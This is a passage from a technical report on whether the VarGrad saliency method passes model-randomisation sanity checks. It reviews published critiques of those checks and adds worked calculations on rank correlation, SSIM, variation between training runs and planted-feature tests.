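Simple models show that VarGrad can pass or fail the weight test, depending on the network.

In logistic regression, VarGrad at pixel $i$ is proportional to $w_i^2$. Replacing the weights with new ones drawn independently gives an unrelated ranking of the pixels, so VarGrad passes the weight-randomization test.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that a linear model's gradient passes the randomisation test because it equals the weights. If the class score is the logit, this gradient is the same for every input, so VarGrad is zero at every pixel before and after randomisation. The two maps are identical even though the two sets of weights are unrelated.

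The third model, which Adebayo and colleagues analysed, is a convolutional network that applies one small filter across the image, passes the results through ReLU units, and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on, so the maps tend to show the edges in the image.

An original calculation in one dimension shows that VarGrad has the same weakness. Take a row of pixels and a filter that multiplies the difference between neighbours by a weight $w$:

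$$S(x) = \sum_j \max\left(0,\ w(x_{j+1} - x_j)\right)$$

Let $a_j$ be 1 when unit $j$ is on and 0 when it is off. The gradient at pixel $j$ is $w(a_{j-1} - a_j)$. Where the row has constant brightness, both differences are zero, so any amount of noise switches each unit on or off with equal probability. The noise in the two differences has a correlation of $-1/2$, because they share pixel $j$ with opposite signs. Both units are then on with probability $1/6$, which gives

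$$\mathrm{VG}_j = w^2\left[\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 - 2\left(\tfrac16 - \tfrac14\right)\right] = \tfrac{2}{3}w^2$$

At a sharp step in brightness, the noise can't switch the unit that spans the step. Each pixel next to the step therefore has only one unit that varies, so its score is $w^2/4$. The VarGrad map is bright in flat areas and dark at edges, like the output of an edge detector with its contrast reversed.

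Changing $w$ to any other nonzero number, positive or negative, multiplies the whole map by a constant. The maps from a trained and a random network of this kind therefore have a rank correlation of 1 for every image. This shows that a structured VarGrad map doesn't require any learning. It does not predict how VarGrad would do on Inception v3, because deep networks combine many filters.

### The reply from Sundararajan and Taly

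Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the workshop paper in *A Note About*, arguing that two choices in the analysis had made Integrated Gradients look insensitive on MNIST.

Taking absolute values discarded the signs of the maps, which hid changes that occurred as the layers were randomised. Without absolute values, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero, and the pictures showed parts of a digit switching from positive to negative.

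Pixels that always score zero can also raise the rank correlation between maps. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero regardless of the network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Sundararajan and Taly showed by simulation that two unrelated positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their entries.

The size of this effect can be worked out exactly for long vectors. If a fraction $k$ of the entries are shared zeros and the rest are unrelated and positive, the rank correlation is

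$$\frac{3k}{3k + (1-k)^2}$$

If two maps are zero at the same pixels and have unrelated positive values elsewhere, their Spearman rank correlation is 0.48 when 20% of the pixels are shared zeros, 0.86 when 50% are and 0.98 when 80% are. Two maps of an MNIST digit could therefore have a correlation of almost 1 even if the network had no influence on the nonzero pixels.

When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the nonzero pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped sharply after the output layer was randomised and then levelled off at about 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the image. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424.

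A variance is never negative, so the rank correlation between VarGrad maps is the same with and without absolute values. If VarGrad's ranking survived randomisation, the loss of signs when taking absolute values could not explain the result, as it might for Integrated Gradients, whose signs the test can restore.

The defence based on black pixels mostly doesn't apply either. Plain VarGrad doesn't multiply by the image, so it doesn't necessarily give a black pixel a value of zero. Neither does VarGrad over Integrated Gradients if the program multiplies by the noisy pixel value.

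VarGrad over Gradient × Input can still pick up the pattern of the image in other pixels, because its formula multiplies the interactions between pixels by $x_i^2$. If these interactions dominate and are about equally strong at every pixel, the map is roughly a copy of the image with each pixel value squared, whatever the model's weights.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how the multiplication affects Integrated Gradients itself. As they randomised an Inception network, the SSIM was almost half as high without the multiplication as with it. In a BERT language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, both versions had a median cosine similarity to the original close to zero after randomisation. They think the image and text results differ partly because text embeddings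 (the lists of numbers that represent words) lack strong spatial patterns.

The results also depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero as soon as the last layer of the Inception network was randomized, with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues included SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, which was sensitive without the multiplier. They did not report on VarGrad.

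### Noise can pass for sensitivity

The reply questioned whether Integrated Gradients should have failed the sanity checks, while *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) questioned the strong results of other methods.

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two kinds of test. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backprop, which does badly in the weight test, did better here than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of rules that includes ε-LRP. They acknowledge that blurring creates unnatural images, so this test isn't perfect.

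Their first explanation is that the weight test rewards noise. SSIM compares two windows $A$ and $B$ using the formula

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{c_1 + 2m_Am_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is the mean score in a window, $v$ is the variance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps whose covariance isn't negative, the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that returned fresh random numbers for every network would achieve this while revealing nothing about any of them. Binder (2023), the supplement to a later version, extends the argument to rank correlation.

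The gradient of a ReLU network behaves much like noise, which helps it pass the randomisation test. VarGrad may lose this advantage because it averages over many noisy copies of the image. A calculation made for this report shows how much that could matter. Suppose the gradient at each pixel is a scale $s_i$, shared by the trained and randomised networks, multiplied by a normal random value that differs between them. Let the logarithm of $s_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical pixel's scale differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6.

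For the absolute gradient, the correlation between the two networks' log scores is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + \pi^2/8} \approx 0.17$$

The figure is about 0.87 for VarGrad with 15 copies, each with its own random value. The two networks have the same amount in common in both cases, yet the gradient would appear to pass and VarGrad would appear to fail. Real networks would also differ in how the true variance is spread over the pixels, which would lower the 0.87 figure.

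SSIM can also be high for unrelated VarGrad maps because the maps are sparse. For scores scaled from 0 to 1, the usual constants are $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$. Two unrelated windows with equal means and a standard deviation of 0.1 have an SSIM of 0.04. If a few extreme pixels set the scale and the standard deviation elsewhere is only 0.005, the SSIM of two such windows rises to 0.95. A high SSIM between VarGrad maps may therefore reflect only that both are nearly black in the same places. Taking the square root of the scores before computing SSIM would reduce the problem.

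### How much a randomised network really changes

Binder and colleagues' second explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, which a faithful map should show.

If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no choice of upper layers can make the output respond to it. A faithful map gives that pixel a low score before and after we randomise the upper layers, which makes the two maps more similar. The same argument applies exactly to VarGrad, because if the lower layers don't respond to pixel $i$ anywhere within reach of the noise, the gradient at that pixel is zero in every noisy copy, and so is its variance.

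Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values, and the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed. The network had mostly stayed the same, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

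They also showed that strongly active units tend to keep their influence when weights are random. They compared two groups of equal size, with every unit in the first at least ten times as active as any unit in the second. If the first group's contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's contribution exceeds it is at most 3.2%. This limit rises to 25% if the second group is 100 times as large as the first.

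Binder and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input, Shapley values and one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation give larger scores to larger contributions, and they use this property to connect activity to saliency. VarGrad need not have this property, so the connection applies to it only by analogy. In a ReLU network, VarGrad depends on which units the noise can switch on or off, and a strongly active unit is often the hardest to switch off.

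Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. They don't reject the basic requirement that a map should depend on the model.

Gupta and Arora (2019) instead modified existing methods to help them pass. Their fix computes a map for every class and removes the less relevant pixels through a competition between the maps. Applying it to VarGrad on ImageNet with 15 noisy copies would require 15,000 gradient maps per image.

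### The task can decide the result

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map of a random network may mark the digit, as a good map of a trained network does. Similarity between the two maps is therefore not evidence for or against the saliency method.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, treat this as confounding. The task affects both the trained model and the images used to test it, so a comparison on one natural task can't isolate the effect of the model. They designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere that a random one has no reason to prefer:

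1. **Half digits.** Delete the bottom half of half of the MNIST images, and train a network to recognise which images are incomplete.
2. **Digits and shapes.** Add a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. Train one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy.
3. **Pairs of photographs.** Place two small ImageNet photographs together, one from each of two groups of five classes, in random positions. The label is the class of the photograph from the first group. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

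In the examples shown, both the gradient and Guided Backprop produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the second and third tasks, the trained networks' maps marked the object that determined the label. The choice of images may therefore partly explain why Guided Backprop failed the original test.

The evidence is visual and covers only these two methods. It shows that a method can fail on one task and pass on another, so a single result on MNIST would not be enough to tell whether VarGrad's maps depend on what the model has learned. The digits-and-shapes task would be a good test for VarGrad, because both networks see the same image and both have learned something. A map that explains the model should highlight whichever of the two, digit or shape, the network was trained to classify.

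The label test also has a confounding problem. Another reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noted that features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorise that image. If so, a map that looks similar after the network is trained on shuffled labels could still be correct.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights may be equally accurate but have different variance maps. Without knowing how much those maps differ, it is hard to judge whether the maps of a trained network and a random network are unusually similar.

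Woerl and colleagues measured this variation for several methods, using 30 networks of each type. For each image they divided the overall size of the average map by the overall size of the standard deviation between runs. A ratio below 1 means that the variation between runs is larger than the part they have in common. These are the averages on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
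|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad over Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Averaging over input noise removed little of the variation between training runs. SmoothGrad over Integrated Gradients did no better than Integrated Gradients alone on any of these networks, although it did slightly better on CIFAR-10. The two methods were evaluated on different samples of images, so small differences between them mean little.

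Woerl and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks from identical starting weights, so that only the randomness of training differed. The gradient's ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but the location of the important features still varied between maps. In smaller networks on Fashion-MNIST, wider layers raised the ratio, while more layers and nonlinear units lowered it.

The study did not test VarGrad, and the same ratio would make it look better than it should. If the gradients at a pixel have mean zero and vary randomly between runs, their average and the ratio both tend towards zero. The squares of those gradients can't cancel, and their ratio is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, for normally distributed gradients, which is better than the plain gradient's result in the table. A variance estimated from 15 such gradients has a ratio of about 2.6, even if every pixel has the same true variance and the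 map contains only sampling error. A fair comparison would use rank correlation, or subtract each map's overall mean first.

Whether variation between runs is a fault in the saliency method depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues wanted to use maps to learn about the data, so they treated differences between networks as noise. Someone explaining one particular network would want its map to differ if that network had learned to use different features.

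These results suggest a control for the randomisation tests. It would compare the similarity between VarGrad maps from two independently trained networks with the similarity between maps from a trained network and a random one. If the maps from the two trained networks are much more alike, they reflect something that training reliably produces. If both pairs are equally similar, whatever the maps share probably comes from the image and the architecture.

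### Features with a known right answer

A more direct check is to plant a feature that the network must use and see whether the map highlights it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, which includes VarGrad, does this with backgrounds that predict the class. It concludes that the methods it tested could reveal reliance on the background, but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training images. *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data* (2021) covers the gradient, Guided Backprop and several other methods, but not VarGrad.

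Finding one planted feature doesn't guarantee finding another, because VarGrad responds to how a network detects a feature as well as to whether it uses it. Suppose a watermark covers 100 pixels and a ReLU unit detects it from their average brightness $s$:

$$v\max(0,\ s - 0.5)$$

On an image with the full watermark, $s = 1$ and the unit is on. The gradient is $v/100$ at each watermark pixel, so a gradient map highlights the watermark. Independent pixel noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ largely cancels in the average of 100 pixels, so $s$ has a standard deviation of 0.02. This puts $s$ 25 standard deviations above the point where the unit switches off, so VarGrad is practically zero at every watermark pixel.

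VarGrad would show less of a watermark that is larger or stands out more clearly. A detector that depends on a single faint pixel would switch on and off far more often under noise, which would give it a higher VarGrad score. Planted-feature tests of VarGrad should therefore vary the size and contrast of the feature. They should also check separately that the network uses the feature, for instance by removing it and measuring the change in the logit.

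### A limit that no test can remove

A VarGrad map can't show some things about a model, such as whether brightening pixel $i$ by 0.1 raises or lowers the logit.

Adding $cx_i$ to any network's logit $f(x)$, or subtracting it, gives two networks with identical VarGrad maps for every image and noise level, because a linear term shifts the gradient by a constant and leaves its variance unchanged. If $c$ is large enough, brightening pixel $i$ raises the first network's logit and lowers the second's. A rule that predicts this direction using only the map predicts "raises" with the same probability for both networks. If it is right about one with probability $q$, it is right about the other with probability $1 - q$, so it can't guarantee more than a 50% chance of being right about each.

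Ordinary networks can represent both versions. Because $t = \max(0, t) - \max(0, -t)$, a network with one hidden layer needs only two more ReLU units to add $cx_i$ to its logit. Using more noisy copies wouldn't help tell the two versions apart, and neither would VarGrad maps of other images.

This is a worst-case result. Training may rarely produce such pairs, and a user who knows more about the network than its VarGrad map may be able to rule one of them out. The result holds for plain VarGrad of a logit, but not for every base method. VarGrad over Integrated Gradients does respond to the added term, but for a purely linear model it returns $\sigma^2w_i^2$, which is the same whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the logit.
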